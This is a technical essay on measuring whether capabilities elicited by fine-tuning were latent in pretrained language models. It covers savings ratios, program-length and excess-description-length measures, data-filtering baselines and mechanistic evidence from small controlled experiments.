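The 1.1% probably understates what a network trained from scratch could do. The learning rates the paper gives for updating every weight, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, are normal for fine-tuning but very low for training from random weights. Better settings would still be unlikely to close the gap. If a worked problem averages 250 tokens, the training set has about 100 million tokens, but the network would need 140 billion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It would also have to learn English as well as arithmetic from those problems.

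Repeating Olmo3-7B's pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens would reach the target, but it would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. One H100 chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 20 years. A model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take the same chip 40 times as long.

### Measuring the saving in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly selects how it responds. To make the hypothesis precise, they measured the length of computer programs instead of training runs.

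Take a task T and a target score. The task complexity C(T) is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program that reaches the score. The conditional complexity C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them. The difference,

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ),

is the information that the model contains about the task. Dividing it by C(T) gives a savings score of the kind Ebbinghaus used, with bits in place of repetitions. If a translation program took 10 billion bits on its own and 5 million with the help of a model, the model would contain 9.995 billion bits of information about translation, and savings would be 0.9995. Compute plays no part, so a short program that runs for a century still counts as short.

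This definition replaces the from-scratch model with the best program anyone could write, including the hand-written adder that was a poor comparison earlier. If the adder takes 2,000 bits, then by this measure no model can contain more than 2,000 bits of information about addition, however well it adds. The measure is therefore informative only about tasks that have no short program.

No procedure can compute either complexity in general. The length of a working program gives only an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist. The team found useful bounds on the conditional complexity using programs that contain a prompt, compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

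They have no comparable estimate of C(T) and acknowledge that finding the shortest program without a pretrained model is difficult. The runs with random weights put no bound on C(T) at 67.6%, because they never got past 1.1%. Those runs would otherwise be the obvious source of an estimate. A few lines of code and a seed can reproduce random weights, so access to them hardly shortens a program, and the complexity given random weights is nearly equal to C(T).

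C(T) still has a loose upper bound, because a program may contain an entire trained network. SmolLM3, another model in the study, has 3 billion parameters and scored 82.8% on GSM8K after its developers' full training. At 16 bits per parameter, less the 20.7% saved by ordinary zip compression, it takes up about 38 billion bits. C(T) at 67.6% can't be much higher than that, but it could be far lower. The information that Olmo3-7B contains about the task could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about 38 billion bits.

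For this reason, Vergara-Browne and colleagues state the hypothesis in terms of the conditional complexity alone. They hypothesize that for many complex tasks, a short program is enough for a pretrained model to score highly. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before adaptation. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% with a program of only 4,358 bits. Most of those bits must be the script that runs the model, because only two kinds of program are that short, and their scripts take 2,832 and 3,704 bits. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best score.

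Unlike the difference, the conditional complexity can be low even when the model does not help with the task. It can never be higher than C(T), because a program can ignore the model. A program of a few hundred bits can reverse a string, so string reversal has a low conditional complexity for every model, even one with random weights. The hypothesis excludes such cases by covering only complex tasks, but this requires knowing that C(T) is high, which the team could only presume.

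The same problem affects their suggestion of using I(T; θ) to judge whether a model's weights are safe to publish. If the model contains little information about a dangerous task, publishing it doesn't make the task easier. A regulator can't determine this from a low conditional complexity, which could mean either that the model contains dangerous knowledge or that the task was easy all along.

### Lowering the target, or reporting a bound

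Choosing an easier target doesn't work for Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, because the from-scratch model can reach at most 1.1% and the pretrained model already scores at least 2.6% before any fine-tuning. F is zero at any target the from-scratch model can reach, and S is missing at any higher target, so no target gives a finite ratio. On IFEval, a low target might allow a comparison, but the comparison would mostly measure how soon each model stops using commas.

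If a from-scratch run stops before reaching the target, an experimenter can report the compute it used as a lower bound on the compute needed. If fine-tuning took 10¹⁸ operations and the from-scratch model had still not reached the target after 10²⁰, the ratio for that training recipe is above 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

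How informative the bound is depends on the failed run. Suppose both versions of Olmo3-7B make one pass through the 100 million tokens of worked problems. Fine-tuning and the failed run each take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so we learn only that the ratio is above 1. Raising the bound to 100 with fresh problems would take 10 billion tokens. Repeating the existing problems 100 times would use as much compute, but a network that has stopped improving would fail after any number of passes, so the bound would depend on how long the experimenter chose to keep training.

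The ratio also has an upper bound if the from-scratch model may train on general text. Repeating all of pretraining and then fine-tuning should reach the target, so the ratio is at most 1 + P/F, where P is the pretraining compute. That is about 59,000 here, or roughly 18,000 if the loss law holds and the new network has a compute-optimal size. Under those assumptions, these runs show only that the saving is between 1 and about 18,000, a range too wide to support a claim about latent capability.

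### Extrapolating from smaller runs

Researchers can estimate the from-scratch cost without a successful full-size run by training small networks from scratch and extrapolating the trend. This is most defensible for average loss, which usually falls smoothly, but small errors in the measured losses produce large errors in the estimate. Suppose that from-scratch runs of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations have reducible losses of 0.80 and 0.56 nats, and the fine-tuned model has reached 0.10. A power law through the two points puts the from-scratch cost at 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the second loss were 0.58, the estimate would be 2.9 × 10²⁵, more than four times as high. More runs would reduce this error, but they would not correct the slope if the networks drift away from their compute-optimal sizes.

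Task scores are riskier to extrapolate, because they can stay near zero as models grow and then jump. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers that solved long sums with some seeds and failed with others. They found that this split can appear in networks much smaller than those at which most seeds succeed. An experimenter who extrapolates from the average score may therefore miss early successes. Running several seeds at each size and recording how many succeed gives a better trend to extend.

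Jumps also occur within a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Some capabilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when the network learned the attention patterns required for the task, meaning which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. If a from-scratch run stops just before such a jump, its scores look the same as those of a run that would never have succeeded. Scores near zero therefore give almost no information about how much more training the task needs.

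Even a good extrapolation may describe a training run that nobody could carry out. If the trend implies that a from-scratch model needs a trillion tokens of grade-school mathematics, the savings ratio can be calculated but not checked, because that much data doesn't exist.

### The limit of transfer

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining instead. He took 15 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each one on samples of 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets, for 750 runs in all, and fitted the law

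L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E,

where p is the number of pretraining steps, each covering about 2.1 million tokens, f is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets disappears and G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. When it is large, even endless pretraining leaves the model with much to learn from the fine-tuning data.

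| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Remaining loss E (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

The encyclopedia has the largest gap, which makes sense because a language model wrote it for the experiment, so its facts could not have been in the pretraining data. The cat genome has a small gap even though it looks nothing like English. Barnett suggests that the genome contains little structure for a model to learn, since the remaining loss is high. He notes that random digits would also appear to transfer well. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that pretraining taught the model something useful.

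Setting pretraining to zero in the law doesn't give the missing from-scratch result, because the law clearly doesn't extend to random weights. The experiments never covered them, since the earliest checkpoint had already seen 537 million tokens. In the version of the law that allows zero pretraining, the bracket becomes A + G. For the encyclopedia, A is 284.8, so the predicted loss after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens is about 122 nats per token. A network that gave each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 possible tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8.

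The early checkpoint could serve as the baseline instead. For the encyclopedia, the bracket falls from 7.54 at that checkpoint to 2.62 at the end of pretraining. To match the final model's loss, the early model would need about 5,400 times as much fine-tuning data, or (7.54/2.62)^(1/0.123). With β at either end of its 95% interval and the other constants unchanged, the multiple would be about 1,100 or 61,000. Using an early checkpoint avoids comparing a fluent model with one that can't yet write a sentence, and all the fine-tuning took less than 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. But matching a model fine-tuned on 1,100 tokens would take about 6 million tokens, far more than any of the experiments used. Barnett also tested only one model size and warns against applying the results to very different models.

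### Excess description length

Other measures need only the pretrained model and its fine-tuning data. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), an estimate of how much generalisable information a model absorbs in fine-tuning. An experimenter calculates it as follows:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on the correct answer. Then update the model and move on to the next example.
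2. Add up these losses over the first pass through the data.
3. Finish training, with further passes if necessary, and measure the average loss on new examples.
4. Multiply that average by the number of training examples and subtract it from the total in step 2.

In symbols,

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L_test is the final loss on new ones. Suppose that two models train on the same five examples. Both start with a loss of 3 bits and finish with a loss of 0.4 bits on new examples.

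| | Losses on the five examples (bits) | Total | 5 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Model B | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.6, 1.2 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

Models A and B have the same loss as each other both before and after fine-tuning, but Model B absorbed almost three times as much information during fine-tuning. Model A behaves as if the first example brought out something it had already learned.

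To see what the total in step 2 means, imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, and then both train their copies on it. The more strongly the model expects an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. For Model A, Bob can reproduce the first pass of training after receiving 4.9 bits. Sending five answers with the finished model would still take 2 bits, so training absorbed the other 2.9.

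If the answers are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new examples, so EDL is close to zero however long it trains. But EDL is also close to zero if the model could already do the task before fine-tuning. An evaluator has to report EDL together with the improvement in performance, since only a large improvement with few absorbed bits suggests elicitation.

EDL also depends on the training settings. In one example from Donoway and colleagues, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the total in step 2 because the model keeps making poor predictions for longer. A badly chosen learning rate could therefore make an existing capability look new. Learning an answer format, such as beginning with "The answer is", also takes bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

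To tell elicitation from teaching, they look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, the first examples provide most of the information and later ones add less and less. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model has to see many parts of a task before it does well on new examples. If a task has K equally common concepts, and learning one saves Δ bits whenever it comes up, the coupon-collector model gives

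EDL/n = (KΔ/n)·[1 − (1 + n/K)·e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 concepts worth 3 bits each, this is 0.14 bits per example with 100 training examples, rises to 0.9 with about 1,790, and falls to 0.3 with 10,000.

This test uses the shape of a curve, but it may still need an outside reference because an experimenter can easily miss the peak, which comes at about 1.79 times the number of concepts. For a card game with 12 rules, the peak would come at about 21 examples. An experimenter whose smallest training set had 50 would see only the decline and might conclude that the model already knew the game.

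*Bits That Count* reports the experiments behind this theory. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories, on tasks that included arithmetic and reasoning. Donoway and colleagues report that the two curve shapes appeared consistently across models and tasks, and that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the answers.

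In the most informative experiment, the team first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related task. The amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. Because the team knew that the model had lacked the skill and then acquired it, this is much stronger evidence than a low EDL in a model whose training nobody can inspect.

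### Counting trained parameters

A related approach limits how many parameters fine-tuning can change, as in the experiments where training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that the share of the gap recovered follows a smooth, S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, across model families, sizes and types of task. The curve has no sudden break to mark where elicitation ends, so whether a few parameters are enough depends on whether the evaluator wants to recover half of the gap or nearly all of it.

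In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The result depended heavily on using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. An evaluator who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have found the capability much harder to elicit.

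The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. In another set of results, the same paper reports 88.2% on GSM8K for the untrained model, a figure from a different team's evaluation. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how the first evaluation prompted the model or read its answers, and have little to do with mathematics.

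The number of parameters also varies between models in ways that are hard to interpret. The next table shows the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that the smaller updates recovered, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Parameters trained | Average before training | Average after full training | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, general | 252 | 32.7% | 48.0% | 80% |
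| 7 billion, general | 196 | 40.3% | 55.2% | 87% |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 196 | 37.2% | 59.5% | 29% |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 392 | 37.2% | 59.5% | 70% |

With 196 trained parameters, the specialised mathematics model recovered a third as large a share of its full-training improvement as the general model of the same size. This probably doesn't mean it had less latent mathematical ability, especially as it scored higher after full training. It also started from a lower average, so the same share of its gap is a larger improvement.

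There is more than one way to count the bits in such a run. The 13 parameters store at most 208 bits, which limits how much knowledge the update could contain. But finding their values in the GSM8K experiment took 90,000 attempts at problems, each producing a reward worth up to 1 bit, so unlocking the capability took up to 90,000 bits of feedback.

### How few bits are few?

Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Whether that is small depends on what it is compared with.

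| Compared with | Size in bits | 5 million bits as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining data | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000003% |
| The model's weights | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.004% |
| The compressed GSM8K training set | 3 × 10⁷ | 17% |
| The task complexity, C(T) | At most about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | At least 0.01% |

The first row has the same defect as F/P, since adding unrelated pretraining text shrinks it. The second row depends on network size. The last row is the right comparison for a savings measure, but nobody knows C(T). Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a program length and score that would count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score without setting a threshold.

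Donoway and colleagues give thresholds based on EDL divided by the number of trainable parameters. They look for the point at which a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning, which is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for tasks they class as elicitation and above 1 for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would reach its limit at 10,000 to 100,000 bits on an elicited task and at more than a million on a taught one. They call these values empirical and say the precise numbers and the theory behind them remain open. A result of 0.4 bits per parameter would fall between the two ranges.

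These thresholds come from cases where the researchers had independent reasons to think a skill was present or absent, so they also rely on a baseline, but it is another model or task instead of a network with random weights. This is practical because a model that already understands English can reach targets that a new network can't. But the comparison has to suit the capability. A threshold from multiplication may not apply to virology, which involves many more separate facts.

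The pre-teaching experiment suggests a way to get a suitable threshold. An evaluator could pretrain a model on data that contains no virology, measure the bits it needs to learn the subject, then teach it virology and measure again. Few outside evaluators could afford to pretrain that model. They could more cheaply use an invented subject about as complex as virology, like the fantasy encyclopedia, which no model can have seen in pretraining. They would then have to show that the two subjects are equally hard to learn.

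## Does a large saving show that the capability was already there?

Suppose that an experimenter has chosen the from-scratch model's size, data and settings well, has trained it for long enough, and still finds a savings ratio of 100. The argument that the pretrained model already had the capability then goes like this:

1. Fine-tuning took a hundredth of the training that the best available from-scratch model needed.
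2. Any model that lacks the capability needs roughly as much training to learn it as the from-scratch model did.
3. The fine-tuning run was therefore too short to teach the capability.
4. If the model can do the task after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't teach it, then the model had the capability beforehand.
5. The capability was therefore latent.

A better from-scratch model strengthens step 1 but not step 2, which treats every model that lacks the capability as if it were blank. But a pretrained model that can't do a task may still have the background to learn it quickly, as with the invented card game.

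Even if latent capabilities take little training to elicit, as Donoway and colleagues suggest, a large saving shows that a capability was latent only if the converse also holds, that a capability which takes little training was already there. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% credence that a model has a particular latent capability, and expects 90% of latent capabilities to give a ratio of at least 100. If only 5% of absent capabilities would also give a ratio that high, observing one raises the credence to 89%. If 60% of absent capabilities would, the credence rises only to 39%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often pretraining makes a task quick to learn without teaching the task itself.

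### Brackets and nonsense

Researchers have tested this by pretraining networks on data that doesn't contain the later task. Hu, Petty and colleagues (*Between Circuits and Chomsky*, 2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before showing them any English. In the bracket language that worked best, every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs of different types may cross, as in ([)]. A 1-billion-parameter model that began with about 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion. That is a savings ratio of about 1.5, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. The model had seen only brackets before its English training, so this saving doesn't show that it already knew English.

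Pretraining on random strings, or on strings that simply repeat, such as 123123, left the models worse at English than no pretraining. Strings that matched the short-range statistics of the bracket language but didn't follow its rule helped less than the bracket language itself. Pretraining seems to help by teaching the model that a token can depend on a much earlier one, with other dependencies in between.

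In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) got similar savings by first training models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. After this warm-up, models reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics, for savings ratios of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), the warm-up data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Models then learned mathematical text and code up to 1.6 times faster. This warm-up helped more than one that used the same number of tokens of ordinary English.

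The most striking results come from summarisation. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained a small transformer on 100,000 documents made of random three-letter "words". The pretraining tasks included copying the first sentence or the sentence that contained a keyword. They then fine-tuned the model on four real datasets. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

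| Summaries of | Random weights | Nonsense pretraining | Ordinary pretraining | Share of the benefit from nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN and Daily Mail) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 86% |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 105% |
| News articles (XSum, shorter summaries) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 38% |

On the first dataset, a network that had seen no real words before fine-tuning closed most of the gap between the random and ordinary columns. Comparing those two columns alone therefore does not show that ordinary pretraining had taught the network to summarise news.

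It apparently did so by learning to copy. When the team changed one of the pretraining tasks so that it no longer involved copying, the score on the first dataset fell from 34.5 to 10.2, about the same as with random weights. The team also tried a pointer-generator network, an older design with a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input, and it scored 29.7 on the first dataset without pretraining. Much of the apparent benefit of pretraining was therefore the ability to copy, which this other from-scratch model has by design. Krishna and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help mainly by giving the optimiser a better starting point, but their experiments indicate that this starting point includes at least one specific skill.

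Pretraining might help only because it leaves the weights at a convenient scale. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tested this on a mostly frozen GPT-2 by drawing random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones. On a task of remembering strings of bits, matching the scale in this way raised accuracy from 76% to 100%, equal to the pretrained weights. On photographs it lowered accuracy from 62% to 57%, while the pretrained weights gave 68%. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their warmed-up networks, which keeps the scale but destroys any structure, and accuracy fell dramatically. So scale matters on some tasks, but it can't account for the whole benefit.

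### Are extreme ratios different?

One could still object that the size of the saving matters. Training on brackets first made English about 1.5 times quicker to learn. If general help speeds up learning only by a factor of 1.5 or 2, it can't explain a ratio of 100 or 1,000.

That is a good reply to the bracket experiments, but some unrelated pretraining has had much larger effects. Jiang and colleagues gave very small transformers 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol. With the same amount of training on this task, accuracy was 10% when the network started from random weights and 98% when it had first trained on brackets, so a savings ratio at a 98% target could be very large. Matching a closing bracket to its opening one is arguably already a kind of recall, which would mean the tasks were not really unrelated. But then "unrelated" has no sharp meaning, and almost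 any structured data will contain part of what some later task requires.

Lu and colleagues found a large ratio too. A frozen random network took 40 times as many steps as their frozen network, pretrained on English, to learn to compare two five-bit strings. On the other six tasks the ratio was between 1 and 4. The ratio of 40 is weak evidence, though, because the random network's attention layers were never trained and the team used the same learning rate for both networks. When Rothermel and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each kind of network, the accuracy gap between frozen pretrained and frozen random networks on handwritten digits shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5. Rothermel's team didn't repeat the bit-comparison task, because networks already solved it perfectly.

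There is also a simple reason to expect extreme ratios without any latent capability. Suppose that learning a task from scratch takes G tokens to acquire the general background and K more to acquire the capability itself. A model that has the background but not the capability needs only K, so its savings ratio is

(G + K)/K = 1 + G/K.

If it takes 9.9 billion tokens to learn English well enough to read virology papers, and another 100 million to learn the virology, a model that knows English but no virology has a ratio of 100. Real learning isn't strictly additive, but the formula shows that a large ratio is the weakest evidence that a capability was already there when the capability requires a lot of background knowledge and little further learning. This is true of most abilities that evaluators test in language models.

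The reply is stronger for tasks that need little background. Chess moves in standard notation contain no English grammar or facts about the world, so a ratio of 100 is harder to attribute to general help in chess than in virology. But the reply is still only a guess until someone measures how much general help a chess model gets.

### A graded series of baselines

One proposed fix is to measure general help directly, by fine-tuning several models that lack the capability but have increasing amounts of everything else. The next table does this for the invented chess model, assuming that 0.1% of its 20 billion pretraining tokens were chess games.

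| Starting point | Chess tokens needed to reach 1.5 bits | Ratio to the fully pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2 billion | 100 |
| Pretrained on bracket strings | 1.25 billion | 62.5 |
| Copy saved after 1 billion tokens of pretraining | 400 million | 20 |
| Full pretraining with all chess removed | 50 million | 2.5 |
| Full pretraining | 20 million | 1 |

With these numbers, most of the saving comes from pretraining on general text, which cuts the tokens needed to learn chess by a factor of 40. The chess in the pretraining data cuts them by only a further factor of 2.5. If the model pretrained without chess had needed 1 billion tokens, the ratio between random weights and full pretraining would still be 100, but the chess data would account for a factor of 50. An evaluator who reports only the ratio of 100 can't tell these cases apart.

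The bracket model takes the least compute to add to the series, but its result depends on which unrelated data the experimenter picks. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) warmed up small language models on a simulated stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the English pretraining that followed. After fine-tuning, these models scored up to 3.9 points higher than models with no warm-up on questions that require several facts in sequence. Models warmed up on a simulated queue, where the first item in is the first out, did worse on these questions than models with no warm-up. An experimenter who tried only the queue would conclude that unrelated pretraining doesn't help. It is safer to try several kinds of unrelated data and report the one that helps most.

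The stack results undermine step 2 of the argument more directly. The warmed-up models were no better at predicting English, and the larger of the two was slightly worse, yet they learned some later tasks faster. In an artificial task where the network follows a chain of links, they reached nearly perfect accuracy on chains of four, which models without the warm-up still couldn't handle by the end of fine-tuning. Two models can therefore predict English about equally well after pretraining but learn a new task at very different speeds, even though neither has trained on it before. The warm-up did not consistently help on questions that required combining or comparing independent facts, so a "general help" factor measured on one task can't simply be applied to another.

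An earlier checkpoint is free to obtain if the developer has published one, and Barnett's transfer experiments show how to make the comparison. But an earlier checkpoint has been trained on less data of every kind. The one in the table was trained on a twentieth of the general text and a twentieth of the chess, so its slower learning could come from either difference.

### Removing the target data

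Pretraining the same network again without the target-related data avoids that problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full dataset and others on versions with documents about a sensitive area of biology removed. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the model trained on the full dataset on tests of unrelated knowledge, but much worse on questions about the removed subject.

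The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about that subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, these models still had less knowledge of the subject than the full model had before any fine-tuning. They could answer questions about it when the prompt included the relevant passage, so they had the general reading ability but lacked the facts.

This supports the savings argument, at least where a capability consists largely of facts. The filtered models had plenty of general background but didn't pick up the missing knowledge quickly. If another model of the same kind reached the full model's level after a few hundred examples, it would be hard to believe it had started out like the filtered ones. However, the result depends on the fine-tuning recipe, and a stronger one might have closed the gap sooner. The study was also designed to make models resistant to tampering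 rather than to measure savings, so it doesn't show how much training the filtered models would need to catch up.

How the data is removed makes a large difference. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by leaving individual medical tokens out of training. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

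The second figure, a slowdown of 7,000, is less exact than it looks because it appears to require extrapolating below the smallest model. If compute-optimal models have 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, their training compute differs by a factor of only about 870. Still, the two filters produce very different baselines from the same corpus, and both have drawbacks. Document filtering misses medical sentences in documents about something else. Token filtering catches more of them, but it also stops the network from learning to produce ordinary medical words. The model then has to learn vocabulary as well as medicine during fine-tuning, which would inflate the apparent contribution of medical knowledge.

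A filtered model may even keep the capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally included a little French. Removing every document written in French would not have prevented this. If the filtered and full models both know some French, they need about the same amount of fine-tuning, and the ratio between them is about 1. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the full model had no head start in French, because the filtered model had the same head start.

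A large gap between the filtered and full models shows that the removed data made the task quicker to learn, but it doesn't quite show that the full model could already do the task. For example, chess columns in newspapers would teach a network the notation, opening names and usual game length, all of which would speed up fine-tuning even if the network still chose its moves badly. In experiments with early mixing, including a small share of target data in pretraining lowered the loss after fine-tuning, but this also leaves open whether the model could do the task before fine-tuning.

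The main practical obstacle is the compute required. Pretraining each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, whereas fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The control therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as much compute as the run it is used to interpret, and for a frontier model only the developer could afford it.

### Evidence from inside the network

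Researchers can also look at which mechanisms in a network produce a capability after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only elicited the capability, the network should mostly use mechanisms that it already had.

In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) adapted a decision task from neuroscience for GPT-2. In the original task, the subject must attend to either the motion or the colour of some dots and then choose left or right. In the text version, the prompt gives a cue and some numbers, and the network must compare the numbers the cue refers to. Ordinary English text would not have exposed GPT-2 to this task. A copy trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained model to reach the same accuracy.

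Lin then switched off, one at a time, the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network uses. The fine-tuned network's performance fell most when it lost certain heads in the middle and later layers. These heads had no obvious connection to the task, and Lin suggests that they developed during pretraining for general language processing. The from-scratch network depended on heads in the first layer, which picked out the numbers in the prompt.

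So fine-tuning gave a tenfold saving on a task that was new to the model, probably because the model reused general machinery. The experiment also shows a problem with any savings ratio. The two networks reached the same accuracy in different ways, so the from-scratch figure measures what it takes to learn a solution that the fine-tuned model doesn't use. Lin's evidence comes from one task, and the paper acknowledges that much of it comes from inspecting attention patterns. Also, a model that has read a lot of English has already encountered number comparisons, even if the task as a whole is new to it.

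Reuse is weak evidence of a latent capability, because a network trained on a bracket language can also reuse what it learned there when it learns English, which it didn't know before. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language. After the network had learned English, they kept those heads and switched off the rest. The network did much better at English than when they kept the same number of heads chosen at random.

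More convincing evidence comes from networks whose training history the researchers control. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a particular letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's instead of a's, on strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. A network could do well on those strings by counting the a's as before and adding one. After this fine-tuning, many of the networks seemed unable to count a's.

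The team tested whether the skill was gone by training the networks to count a again, which it calls reverse fine-tuning. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with b, the skill came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. A comparison network that had previously learned to count only b needed 4,500 steps, so the savings ratio was between 4.5 and 45. In this case, the researchers knew that the network had once had the skill.

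Jain and colleagues had evidence besides the speed of relearning. When the first round of fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the networks better at counting a's again. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the network's internal signals. Neither method retrains the network, so together they are much better evidence that the skill had survived than a savings ratio is. Jain and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around an old capability.

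These experiments support the claim that a hidden skill is quick to bring back. They give less support to the claim that a skill which appears quickly was already there, because the researchers had put the skill there themselves. Nobody has a list of the skills that an ordinary model gained in pretraining, so a capability that appears within a few steps of fine-tuning could be recovered or just easy to learn.

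### When a small saving hides a capability

The counting experiments also include a case where the ratio is misleadingly low. When the original pretraining had included very little practice with b, relearning to count a took about 3,000 steps, against 4,500 for the comparison network. An evaluator would probably dismiss a ratio of 1.5, which is no bigger than the benefit of brackets for English, even though removing a few neurons restored the skill in this same kind of network.

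The comparison network was a demanding baseline because it could already count a different letter. As the baselines in the graded series get closer to the pretrained model, general help explains less of the saving, but the remaining saving also gets smaller and easier to miss.

Measuring too late can also hide a capability. Jain and colleagues trained language models to write simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pretrained another model without any twist stories. They then taught all the models to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for this filtered model and for two of the suppressed models, which started at the same level.

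| Model | Before training | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before training, the three models look identical. After 3,000 steps, the filtered model, which had never seen a twist, has caught up with one suppressed version and overtaken the second, so the saving is visible only in between. If the target is 44%, the second suppressed version reaches it by step 30 and the filtered model by step 300, a ratio of about 10. An experimenter who first measured at step 3,000 would find no saving.

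Nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the team scored only about 16 stories at each point. Differences of 10 percentage points between individual models therefore mean little. But all six suppressed models were ahead of the filtered one after both 30 and 300 steps, so the early advantage is probably real.

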